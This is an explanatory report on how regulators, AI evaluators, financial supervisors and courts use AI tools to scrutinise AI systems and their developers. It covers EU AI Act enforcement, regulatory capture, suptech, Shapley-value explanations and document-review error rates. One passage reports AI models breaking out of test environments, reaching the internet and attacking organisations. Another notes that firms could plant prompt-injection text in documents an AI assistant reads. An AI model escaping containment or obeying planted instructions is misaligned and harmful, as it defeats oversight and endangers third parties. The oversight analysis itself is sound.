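# How regulators and courts use AI tools to scrutinize AI systems

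## Who examines AI developers and why they know less

Regulators, government evaluators and courts now have to judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems that they did not build. A bank supervisor may need to know whether a lending model treats applicants fairly. A government laboratory may need to find out whether a new model could help someone break into a power grid, and a judge may need to decide whether a chatbot's maker ignored a known defect. The company that built the system nearly always knows more about it than they do, and many of these bodies have started using AI tools to learn more. This report uses "examiner" to mean any of these bodies, or anyone in a lawsuit who has to judge an AI system or its developer.

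Many of the systems at issue are large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from huge amounts of text and can read, write, answer questions and use software tools. An agent is an LLM that has been given a set of tools and a task with many steps. It might search files, run a program, read the result and choose its next action. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Most frontier developers keep their models' trained parameters, or weights, on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model. An examiner can therefore test an open-weight model without asking permission, but usually cannot do the same with a frontier model.

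### The examiners and their powers

Financial supervisors, such as central banks and securities regulators, can require the firms they license to hand over data, answer questions and admit inspectors. They can fine a bank, restrict its business or ultimately withdraw its licence. They usually examine how the bank uses AI. If the bank bought its model from a developer that the supervisor does not license, the supervisor often has to ask about the model through the bank.

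Product regulators decide whether goods are safe enough to sell. For many medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence before sale and block the sale. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, national market surveillance authorities instead check AI systems already on sale, and can request documents, evaluate the systems and impose fines. A separate authority may do this for financial institutions (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact, but by March 2026 the European Commission's list held only eight contact points out of 27. The law's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI used in sensitive decisions about people, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

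The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Both started without the power to compel a developer to hand over a model, so they have relied on agreements with the companies. They can report their findings to the developer, to ministers and sometimes to the public, but they cannot fine anyone or stop a release on their own authority.

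A court can hear expert witnesses, award damages, forbid a practice and order a company to disclose internal documents. But it decides only the disputes brought to it, and it depends on the parties for most of its evidence and technical explanation.

### What the EU can demand from frontier developers

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) counts the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. These developers must all document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and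 reduce "systemic" risks, which include large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Enforcement can proceed in steps, each under its own article of the Act:

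- Under Article 91 the AI Office can require documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself, if the documents do not suffice or if the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, raises an alert about systemic risk.
- Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.
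- Under Article 101 the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that withholds information or access also risks a fine.

The rules for evaluations under Article 92 define "access" in unusual detail. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while someone is interacting with it. It can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more if the evaluation calls for it. Where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it, the Commission can tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise,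 the developer might learn from the logs what the evaluators were looking for.

Under the same rules, the Commission considers an outside expert's ties to the industry before appointing them. These include shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer under examination or its competitors over at least the previous twelve months.

The AI Office's first tool of choice is a technical "compliance dialogue" with the developer, and it uses its formal powers only when dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect.

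In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It had also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Separately, it had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had left informal questions unanswered.

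In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office reportedly found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

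*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission had not yet opened any. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the Commission's spokesperson, it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

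It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the AI Office has no authority over them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would have no authority over much of what happens before a model is released, when the developer may be the only one who has it.

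### Three parts of the expertise gap

The expertise gap is the difference between what a developer knows about its AI system and what an examiner knows or can find out. It has three parts: skill, access to information, and resources (computing power and staff time). The distinction matters because a remedy for one part may do nothing for the others.

Examining AI developers takes people who understand how models are trained and tested, and who can tell a good safety test from a poor one. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel argues that the regulated companies hold almost all of this expertise, and that public bodies struggle to recruit because private employers pay more. Public bodies do have some experts, but too few. Virkkunen has told the European Parliament that most staff in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office has also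 appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and it buys outside help, for instance through a tender that includes the evaluation of agents.

Examiners need access to information as well as technical skill, because even a highly skilled engineer cannot assess a test result that the developer keeps private. Intellectual property rights protect much of what an examiner would want to see. A legal right to demand documents helps, but the examiner still has to know which documents exist and what to ask for. Even basic facts can be missing. Months after the companies disclosed the summer's incidents, the Commission was still asking them how many there had been.

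Testing a frontier model can mean running it thousands of times and reading long records of what it did, which takes computers and many hours of skilled labour. An evaluator with a slow connection could run only a few of its planned tests, so the official English text on EUR-Lex allows the Commission to set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of the access it receives.

In spring 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply from Virkkunen reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. The newest figure is about 40, from New York Times reporting in late September that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The small differences may be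 due to who was counting and when. None of the figures points to growth since the enforcement powers took effect.

Forty people is little more than one person per company that received a request in August, although only some of those companies make the most advanced models. The office also has other duties, including supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, roughly four times the number now in the safety unit.

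Some examiners lack technical expertise, while others lack access or staff. A court can order a company to disclose its files but has no engineers of its own to read them. The UK institute employs specialist researchers but has depended on developers' consent to see their unreleased models. The AI Office has a legal right of access but only about forty people to exercise it.

### Regulatory capture

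Examiners who know too little about AI have to learn from others, and the people who know most work for the companies being examined. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, which von Knebel defines as the process through which special interests shape state action to serve private rather than public goals.

Material capture works through money and jobs. Companies donate to campaigns, or officials go easy on a firm that might later hire them. Von Knebel gives examples from older American industries. Boeing lobbied to be allowed to certify its own work, and critical safety problems in the 737 MAX went undetected. Drug companies pay fees that fund much of the FDA's review work, and approvals have become faster while safety withdrawals after approval have increased. These two trends coincided, but that does not prove the fees caused the withdrawals.

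Cultural capture can happen without money changing hands. Officials may come to see the industry's engineers as members of their own group, defer to them because of their status, or feel loyal to people they have worked with for years. This is a particular risk in AI because the field is small and a regulator that wants technical staff will often have to recruit from the companies or lend people to them.

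Moves between regulators and industry do not always corrupt officials. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, which would reward officials for competence. But other evidence shows that commissioners who later took jobs in industry became more favourable to it during their last year in office. Banning such moves, however, makes public jobs less attractive to the people regulators most need.

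Von Knebel adds the risk of information capture, which follows directly from the expertise gap. A company can overwhelm a regulator with complex material or show it only favourable information. Officials who cannot check what they receive may reach the company's conclusion in good faith. The risk is greater when an agency is understaffed, because it relies more on information from the industry.

Civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint about the AI Act in an open letter that Uuk described in November. They argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as those on computing use and test results.

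### What examiners want from AI tools

Examiners use AI tools to sort records, such as the data that banks report to their supervisors or the company emails that one side in a lawsuit must hand to the other. Many financial authorities already use AI in their work. Examiners also use AI tools to test systems, and can have one AI model send thousands of questions to another and score the answers. The tools can also help them check a developer's claims by comparing what it has told the public or a regulator with its internal records.

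AI tools help most directly with staff time, because they can read a million documents, more than any agency could hire people to read. They may also supply some skill, if a capable model can explain an unfamiliar technique to an official or point out a flaw in a test. They help much less with access, since they can analyse only the material that the examiner has obtained.

Frontier developers make many of the most capable AI tools that examiners could use, and an agency can lose access to a tool it does not control, as the FDA did with an AI model its staff had been using. AI tools could narrow the gap between examiners and developers, but they could also make examiners dependent on the companies they are supposed to examine.

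## How financial supervisors use AI on the firms they oversee

Financial supervisors regularly receive large amounts of information from the firms they license. Banks report their loans and capital, brokers report their trades, and payment companies submit audit reports. Supervisors have long used software to process this material. Suptech, short for supervisory technology, is the software and data analysis that financial authorities use to oversee firms. It ranges from simple spreadsheet checks to agents built on LLMs.

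Supervisors use most suptech to monitor firms and markets, for example to find a bank with weak controls, a trader who may be manipulating prices, or a payment company that is breaking the rules. Only a small part of it inspects the AI these firms use. The rest is still relevant to AI oversight because staff are scarce there too.

### From a firm's report to a supervisor's decision

Firms send supervisors figures in a set format, or documents such as board minutes and annual reports. Software checks the figures for missing entries, totals that do not add up and conflicts with earlier reports, and sorts the documents by type and topic. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), Herrera, Chitman and Zárate Moreno of the Inter-American Development Bank argue that AI can take over many of these routine checks and leave staff more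 time for judgement.

The software then looks for anomalies, most simply by comparing a firm with its peers. Suppose similar lenders have an average of 2% of their loans in arrears, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the lenders differ) of 0.5 percentage points. The software would flag a lender that reports 4%, which is four standard deviations above the average, but not one that reports 2.4%. Machine-learning tools can compare many figures at once and detect combinations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as falling arrears alongside rising complaints about debt collection.

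A flag only gives the supervisor a reason to investigate. The lender with 4% in arrears may serve riskier customers, and a lender with average figures may have made them up. A human supervisor therefore reads the file, questions the firm and decides whether to act.

LLMs can read documents that follow no fixed format, so software can now handle a wider range of material. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) describes several examples from a survey by the Financial Stability Institute (FSI). The FSI is part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an international organisation owned by central banks.

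One authority built a tool to analyse the annual compliance reports that outside auditors write on payment companies. The reports are long and arrive as scanned pages, slides or tables. The tool first converts the images to text. An LLM then summarises the text by topic and rates how well each company complies with the rules. Supervisors see the results on a dashboard, which helps them choose which companies to examine next and which may deserve enforcement action.

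If the LLM wrongly rates a company as non-compliant, supervisors will probably discover the mistake when they examine the company, but they may never examine a company that it wrongly rates as compliant.

Another authority was developing a tool to assess recovery plans, in which the largest banks set out how they would restore their finances after a severe shock. The tool checks whether each plan contains the required elements, classifies them against set criteria and gives a reason for each finding. It also lists the points that need a closer look. Supervisors receive the results in an Excel file and make the final assessment. The plans vary widely in form, but some authorities already assess them with a standard template, which gives the model a fixed set of questions to answer.

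In a third, more ambitious project, an authority wanted an LLM to read the minutes of a bank's board meetings and estimate how far each director dominated the discussion, how much opinions differed and how much risk there was to the bank's reputation. Judging how dominant a director is is much harder than checking whether a recovery plan lists assets to sell, so it is also harder to know when the tool is wrong. The authority's most immediate problem, though, was keeping the sensitive minutes secure.

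Several authorities were also building chatbots to answer supervisors' questions about regulations. These use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and an LLM uses them to write an answer. The chatbot cites the passages, and Prenio writes that for one such tool this removes the "black box" problem. That seems too strong, because a supervisor can use a citation to check whether a rule supports the answer, but not whether the search missed a more relevant rule.

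When the FSI ran its survey in early 2025, supervisors mostly used generative AI for simpler tasks like drafting and editing inspection reports, translating documents and summarising news. They often used public tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Using generative AI was optional in most authorities, and only one had a generative AI tool that staff needed to complete a supervisory process.

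### The FCA's plans for agents

The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. In June 2026 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" in its monitoring of wholesale markets, where financial institutions trade with one another, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law*.

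The FCA's board had also asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI would change retail finance. In July, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommended that the FCA consider an "agentic supervisory model". Currently, firms submit evidence, and supervisors read it, compare it with the rules and send follow-up questions. Under the proposal, AI agents would sort the submissions, test the evidence against what the FCA expects, write requests for more information and log unresolved issues.

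Mills describes five roles for the human who works with an AI system:

- An operator uses the AI as a tool.
- A collaborator plans and acts together with it.
- A consultant receives options and a recommendation from the AI, and decides.
- An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
- An observer lets the AI act within agreed limits and watches the results.

Mills recommends letting the FCA's agents operate up to the approver level, but not at the observer level. So an agent could draft a demand for documents, but a supervisor would have to approve it. Supervisors would also remain responsible for intervention and enforcement decisions.

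The proposal would also let the FCA look for problems that no single firm can see. Many firms now rely on the same AI models, so a change to one model could affect every firm that uses it at once. Suppose 40 lenders use the same model, and each normally rejects 300 of the 1,000 applications it receives from a particular group of customers. An update to the model raises the rejection rate from 30% to 31%.

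Each lender now rejects about ten more applicants. The number of rejections at each lender varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 14, so the lender has no reason to notice the increase. Across all 40 lenders, there are about 400 extra rejections, and the standard deviation is only about 92. A supervisor who could combine the figures would have strong evidence that something had changed. This would let the supervisor examine AI through its effects, without inspecting the model.

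But the supervisor would need prompt, comparable data from every lender. Mills acknowledges that firms would have to supply more structured data and small firms might need simpler systems and more time. If firms' agents are to communicate with the FCA's, both sides will also need ways to verify an agent's identity, limit what it may do and record its actions.

The FCA's board and executives decide whether to adopt Mills's recommendations. In October the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator", according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. It wants to automate more of its supervision, analyse what firms are doing and intervene sooner. It is still unclear how often its agents would miss misconduct or raise false alarms.

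### How many authorities use AI

Three recent surveys give very different impressions of how far financial authorities have progressed with AI. Prenio reports that 32 of 42 authorities were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that only about two in ten regulators had reached an advanced stage of AI adoption. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) concluded that suptech (supervisory technology) "is no longer experimental", according to Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026).

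| Survey | When authorities answered | Authorities | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSI (Prenio) | January to March 2025 | 42 | Generative AI in supervision | 32 experimenting, developing or using; 12 of them using |
| IOSCO (Starling Insights) | Early 2025 | 49 | Suptech of any kind | Half had a dedicated suptech budget |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025 to January 2026 | 130 | AI of any kind, across the whole authority | 25 at an advanced stage |

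Much of the difference comes from what counts as adoption. In the FSI survey, 76% of authorities were doing something with generative AI, but only 29% were already using it. The Cambridge survey sorted regulators into five stages. Ten had very limited AI activity or none, 52 were exploring, 43 were running pilots, 23 were "scaling" and two were "transforming". If adoption means the last two stages, 19% of the regulators had adopted AI. The figure rises to 52% if pilots count, and to 92% if exploring counts as well.

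The surveys also sampled different kinds of authority. The FSI questioned members of its Informal Suptech Network, who share experience with these tools and so were probably more interested in them than most authorities. The FSI found no marked difference between rich and emerging economies. The Cambridge survey had a much broader sample, in which 33% of regulators in advanced economies had reached the last two stages, against 10% in emerging and developing economies. Perhaps the FSI's network attracts mainly those emerging-economy authorities that already have the money and staff to experiment.

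An authority can also be advanced overall and still use AI for only a few tasks. The most common use in the Cambridge survey was detecting market misconduct. Of the 74 regulators for which this task was relevant, 23 were piloting or using AI for it, but only seven had fully deployed it. Five of 108 regulators had fully deployed AI for supervision and inspection processes.

IOSCO published its survey results on 18 June 2026, but they describe the situation more than a year earlier. The 49 authorities in the survey oversee more than three-quarters of the global securities market by value, so it is a good guide to the large markets. But the survey covers all supervisory technology (suptech), so a regulator with an ordinary database and a dashboard could count as an adopter without using AI.

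All three surveys rely on what authorities reported about themselves, but they give a fair idea of the obstacles because authorities in different samples reported similar ones. In the IOSCO survey, 86% of authorities rated cyber and data security risks as a high or critical barrier. Authorities in the FSI survey most often mentioned outdated computer systems, data security and a lack of technical skills. In the Cambridge survey, 46% of regulators used no cloud computing and 24% used no foundation models (large general-purpose models such as LLMs), although almost half used models from OpenAI.

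The surveys show much less about whether the tools work. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of regulators said it was hard to measure the value of their AI. An authority may know that its staff write reports faster with AI, but not whether they find more misconduct.

Buying a tool may also do little for an authority that has no experience with AI. According to a World Bank summary in the Cambridge report, the emerging-economy authorities with more advanced uses of generative AI had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. This is a correlation, and richer authorities may have started earlier. But it fits the complaint about missing skills, and it suggests that suptech adds to an authority's expertise more readily than it makes up for a lack of it.

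### How supervisors inspect banks' AI

Before supervisors can inspect a bank's AI, they need to know what AI the bank has. Most do not collect this information regularly. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 24% of authorities collect data on firms' adoption of AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. Only 18% collect data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers, and 16% on the risks, data quality and governance of AI models. Just 5% collect data on possible discrimination, although half of the regulators surveyed ranked biased algorithms among the five greatest risks of AI in finance.

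The same survey covers 28 tasks for which regulators might use AI, from handling complaints to running stress tests. None is specifically the inspection of a firm's AI model, though some of these inspections may fall under general supervision. The list shows that suptech is still largely about other tasks.

Financial supervisors have begun work on inspecting AI. IOSCO (2026) published a toolkit in May 2026 to help securities regulators oversee the AI systems that firms use. Mills recommended that the FCA build its own capability to assess AI models used in finance, so that it doesn't rely only on assessments by firms and their suppliers. The FCA would test models where useful but would not certify them.

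*Project Noor*, from the BIS Innovation Hub, is a more technical attempt. The hub develops experimental technology for central banks, and its Hong Kong centre is working with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the FCA on a prototype that would let supervisors examine a bank's model themselves. It would show which factors influenced a decision, such as a refused mortgage, and how changing those factors would change the decision. Supervisors could also use it to test whether the model is robust and treats similar customers alike.

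Noor is meant to let supervisors form an opinion of a bank's models without relying on the bank's account. Banks would still have to explain their own models, and Noor does not set an official standard for explanations. The BIS lists the project as ongoing. Its project page, last updated in August 2025, describes the aims and methods but gives no test results.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project AISE* (AI Supervisory Enablement) explores an AI assistant that would help supervisors organise and analyse material about the firms they oversee. It differs from Noor, which would help them understand a model that a bank uses to make decisions.

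AISE's developers at the hub's Toronto centre use only synthetic data, modelled on the supervision of retail payments. They run different designs under identical conditions to see which parts are worth their added complexity. One design might use fixed calculations, and another might use an LLM that can write only within set limits. They also test whether the outputs stay tied to evidence and whether a human can review them properly.

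Security is a central concern in the AISE project. A supervised firm writes many of the documents that an assistant would read, and it could hide text in them that an LLM treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. The project favours systems that an authority can run on its own computers, partly because supervisors handle confidential data. It was ongoing in April 2026.

### How a Shapley value explains a credit score

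Tools for explaining AI models often use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. When applied to an AI model, the method treats the inputs as the members and divides the model's output among them.

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a credit score based on income and debt. The score is 50 with neither input, 70 with income only, 40 with debt only, and 65 with both. The question is how much each input contributed to the 15-point increase from 50 to 65.

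The answer depends on which input comes first. Income adds 20 points if it comes before debt, but 25 if it comes after. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 70 − 50 = +20 | 65 − 70 = −5 |
| Debt, then income | 65 − 40 = +25 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +22.5 | −7.5 |

The applicant's income therefore contributes +22.5 points and the debt −7.5. Together they make +15, exactly the difference to be explained. For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is:

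φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that does not contain *i*, and |S| is its size. v(S) is the score with only those inputs, so the last bracket is the change in the score when *i* is added. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*. The formula adds up the results for every possible S.

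Two inputs give four combinations, as in the example, but 20 give more than a million. Software therefore usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations, or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

A supervisor could use such values to question a bank, for example by asking why an applicant's postcode contributes −30 points when the bank says its model relies mainly on income and debt.

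### What the explanation cannot prove

The FSI's *Managing explanations* (2025) warns that current techniques for explaining AI models can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. An explanation of a credit score, for example, can mislead even when its arithmetic is correct.

Most models cannot calculate a score with an input missing. To find the score "with income only", the software has to fill in a value for debt, usually from a reference group of other applicants, which someone has to choose. With a higher-income group, the score with neither of the applicant's own inputs might be 60 instead of 50, the score with income only 66, and the score with debt only 52. The full score would still be 65, because it uses the applicant's real income and debt.

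Income would now contribute +9.5 points, less than half as much as before, and debt −4.5. Both sets of values are correct for the same applicant and model. They differ because each compares the applicant with a different group. A bank that wants to play down an input could choose a group that makes that input's contribution look small.

The choice of inputs also affects how many points each one receives. If the model in the original example used both salary and monthly bank deposits, and either one gave it all the income information it needed, each would receive about +10.8 points. Income would matter almost as much as before, but anyone looking at the two entries separately could think it had become much less important.

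Shapley values also do not show that a model is fair. A model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity may still use a postcode that closely tracks it, and the Shapley values will then attribute the effect to the postcode. The supervisor has to compare the model's decisions across ethnic groups to find out whether it disadvantages any of them, and may need data that the bank does not hold.

An accurate explanation of a score does not show that the score is right, since a badly trained model's bad score can also be explained accurately. The +22.5 points describe how the model used income in one calculation. They do not show that people with higher incomes are more likely to repay, or that this applicant would repay if they earned more.

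A dishonest bank could go further by exploiting the way the software fills in missing values. The software often creates applicants who would hardly ever exist, such as someone with a very low income and an enormous mortgage. A developer could write a model that detects these odd combinations and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. The explanation would then rest largely on the fair behaviour. The supervisor would have a better chance of noticing the discrimination in the bank's actual decisions, but few authorities collect data on bias.

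A supervisor who can run the software independently, as Noor intends, can try several reference groups and see whether the result changes. This gives the bank less control over the explanation. The supervisor still needs enough expertise to know that these choices exist, and enough access to run the model on real cases.

Explanations may also be unnecessary for some purposes. *Managing explanations* suggests that regulators may have to accept a trade-off between how well a model performs and how easy it is to understand. If a bank uses a complex model to calculate how much capital it needs, regulators could allow the model only for certain kinds of risk or set an "output floor", a minimum that applies whatever the model calculates. Either measure limits the damage from a mistake without requiring anyone to understand how the model made it.

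### What carries over to AI developers

Financial supervisors' tools for reading documents are the easiest to apply to AI developers. A developer's safety documentation, like a bank's recovery plan, is long, varies in form and should contain certain elements. An LLM could check which elements are missing and compare the document with the developer's other statements. As with a recovery plan, a complete document could still be untrue, so somebody would have to check its claims.

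Comparing firms with their peers works less well for frontier AI developers. There are many banks, and they report the same quantities under the same definitions every year. There are only a few frontier developers, and they often test their models in different ways. Even if five of them reported the same measure, the rule that flagged the lender with 4% of its loans in arrears could not work, because no number in a set of five can be more than about 1.8 standard deviations from the set's average.

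Borrowers eventually repay or default, so a bank supervisor can compare a model's predictions with what happened. But many of the risks that worry examiners of frontier models, such as help with a biological weapon, are rare or have never occurred. There may be no past cases to check predictions against, and waiting for some is not acceptable.

Financial supervisors have also had the right to inspect banks for decades, while the EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August. Some authorities assign examiners to the largest banks full time. These resident examiners learn how a bank really makes decisions, which reports its managers trust and whom to ask when a figure looks odd. Software can help them follow up a suspicion, but much of their knowledge comes from working on site.

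When a supervisor has to ask about a developer's model through the bank that uses it, the bank may not know how the developer trained it. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 63% of financial firms built some of their AI systems on outside companies' foundation models. *Managing explanations* warns that using outside models makes it even harder for banks to meet existing rules on managing model risk.

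Shapley values work well for credit models because they have a limited number of named inputs and produce a single number. An LLM may receive thousands of words and produce a long answer, or spend hours using software tools. An examiner could calculate how much each word of a question affected the probability of one word in the answer, but that would explain very little about the whole answer. Examiners of frontier models also need to know what a model might do in untested situations, which they cannot learn from an explanation of one past answer.

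## How software sorts documents in lawsuits and how its errors are measured

Discovery is the stage before a civil trial when each side has to hand over documents that bear on the dispute. Under US federal rules, a party can ask for anything relevant, as long as the request is proportionate to the case and the material is not privileged, as confidential communication with lawyers usually is. If users sue a chatbot's maker over a defect, they can ask for test results and for the emails and chat messages in which its staff discussed the problem.

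But the company searches its own files, and its opponents see only the documents it hands over. They need some way to find out how much the search missed.

A large case can involve tens of millions of documents, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*. *A Sprint to the Finish*, by Everlaw, which sells review software, suggests that 60 documents an hour is a reasonable speed for a human reviewer. At that speed, one person would need nearly 17,000 hours to read a million documents, or about eight years of full-time work.

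Document review is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a case in which handling 322,524 documents cost almost $792,000, or about $2.45 each. It also cites a 2012 RAND survey in which review made up 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. Three of the paper's five authors work at Relativity, which sells document review software.

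### From keywords to written instructions

In a keyword search, lawyers choose words and the software returns every document whose searchable text contains them. But people describe the same thing in different ways. A search for "defect" would miss an email about "the refund weirdness" and return every message that mentions a defect in an office printer.

Lawyers can also overestimate how well their searches work. In a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, experienced lawyers who knew the files thought they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they were finding about 20%.

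Technology-assisted review (TAR) is the use of software to decide which documents are relevant and must be handed over. The TAR tools that became common in the 2010s use a classifier, a program that learns from examples. The older version works as follows:

1. Lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or not relevant.
2. The software learns which patterns of language distinguish the two groups, and scores all the other documents.
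3. Lawyers label a separate random sample, the control set, and compare their labels with the software's predictions. The software does not learn from this set.
4. If the predictions are poor, the lawyers label more examples and train the software again.
5. Once more training no longer helps, the lawyers choose a cut-off score. People review the documents above it and set the rest aside.

A newer version, continuous learning, combines training with review. The software puts the highest-scoring documents at the front of the queue and uses each human decision to update the scores of the rest. Reviewers stop when they find almost nothing relevant. They usually find most of the relevant material sooner this way, but the software may keep giving low scores to a kind of document that nobody has labelled. Better tools therefore add some random documents to the queue.

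Both versions need many consistent human labels, and a reviewer's mistakes become part of the training data. Quinn Emanuel's *The Evolving Landscape of AI in Defensive Document Discovery* (2026) notes that classifiers can also perform poorly on documents that resemble none of the examples. Classifiers have been less effective at finding privileged documents than relevant ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), so many lawyers still check for privilege one document at a time.

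An LLM can instead work from written instructions, much like those lawyers give human reviewers. The instructions explain the dispute, name the important people and describe what counts as relevant. Lawyers try them on a small sample, read the documents where they disagree with the LLM, and rewrite any unclear instructions. They then test the instructions on a new random sample before running them on the whole collection. For each document, the LLM gives a label and a reason, often with quotations from the text.

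This method needs far fewer labelled examples, but it depends heavily on the wording of the instructions. Quinn Emanuel warns that the LLM does not keep learning during the full run, as a continuous-learning classifier does, so lawyers have to find mistakes in the instructions before that run starts. Many tools also cannot process images, audio or certain spreadsheets, so people have to review those separately.

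### Recall, precision and elusion

Three measures describe how well a review worked:

- Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found: relevant documents found ÷ all relevant documents.
- Precision is the share of the documents marked relevant that really are relevant: relevant documents found ÷ all documents marked relevant.
- The elusion rate is the share of the discarded documents that were in fact relevant: relevant documents discarded ÷ all documents discarded.

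Recall matters most to the side requesting documents, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody knows how many relevant documents there are. Lawyers can estimate it by reading a random sample of the discarded documents.

Suppose software sorts 1,000,000 documents and marks 200,000 as relevant with a precision of 85%, so 170,000 of those are relevant. Lawyers read a random sample of 2,000 from the 800,000 it discarded and find that 20 are relevant. The estimated elusion rate is 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%, which suggests that the software missed about 8,000 relevant documents.

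| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 170,000 | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| Discarded (estimated) | 8,000 | 792,000 | 800,000 |

The estimated recall is 170,000 ÷ 178,000, or about 95.5%.

Another random sample might have contained 15 relevant documents, or 26. At the usual 95% confidence level, finding 20 in 2,000 is compatible with a true elusion rate of about 0.6% to 1.5%. The software would then have missed between about 4,900 and 12,300 relevant documents, so recall is probably between 93% and 97%. The lawyers learned this by reading one in 400 of the 800,000 discarded documents. The calculation treats the 85% precision as known. In practice, the lawyers would estimate it from another sample, but a small error in that estimate would hardly change the result.

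A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a collection of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. The review discards 491,500, and a sample of 1,500 of these contains ten relevant documents. The elusion rate is only 0.67%, lower than in the previous example. But 0.67% of the discarded documents is about 3,300, a third of all the relevant ones. Recall is therefore about 67%, though with sampling error it could be anywhere between 41% and 83%.

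The estimate is so uncertain because it depends on just ten documents. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, lawyers need a sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 2% of the collection is relevant, they would have to read more than 19,000 documents to find that many.

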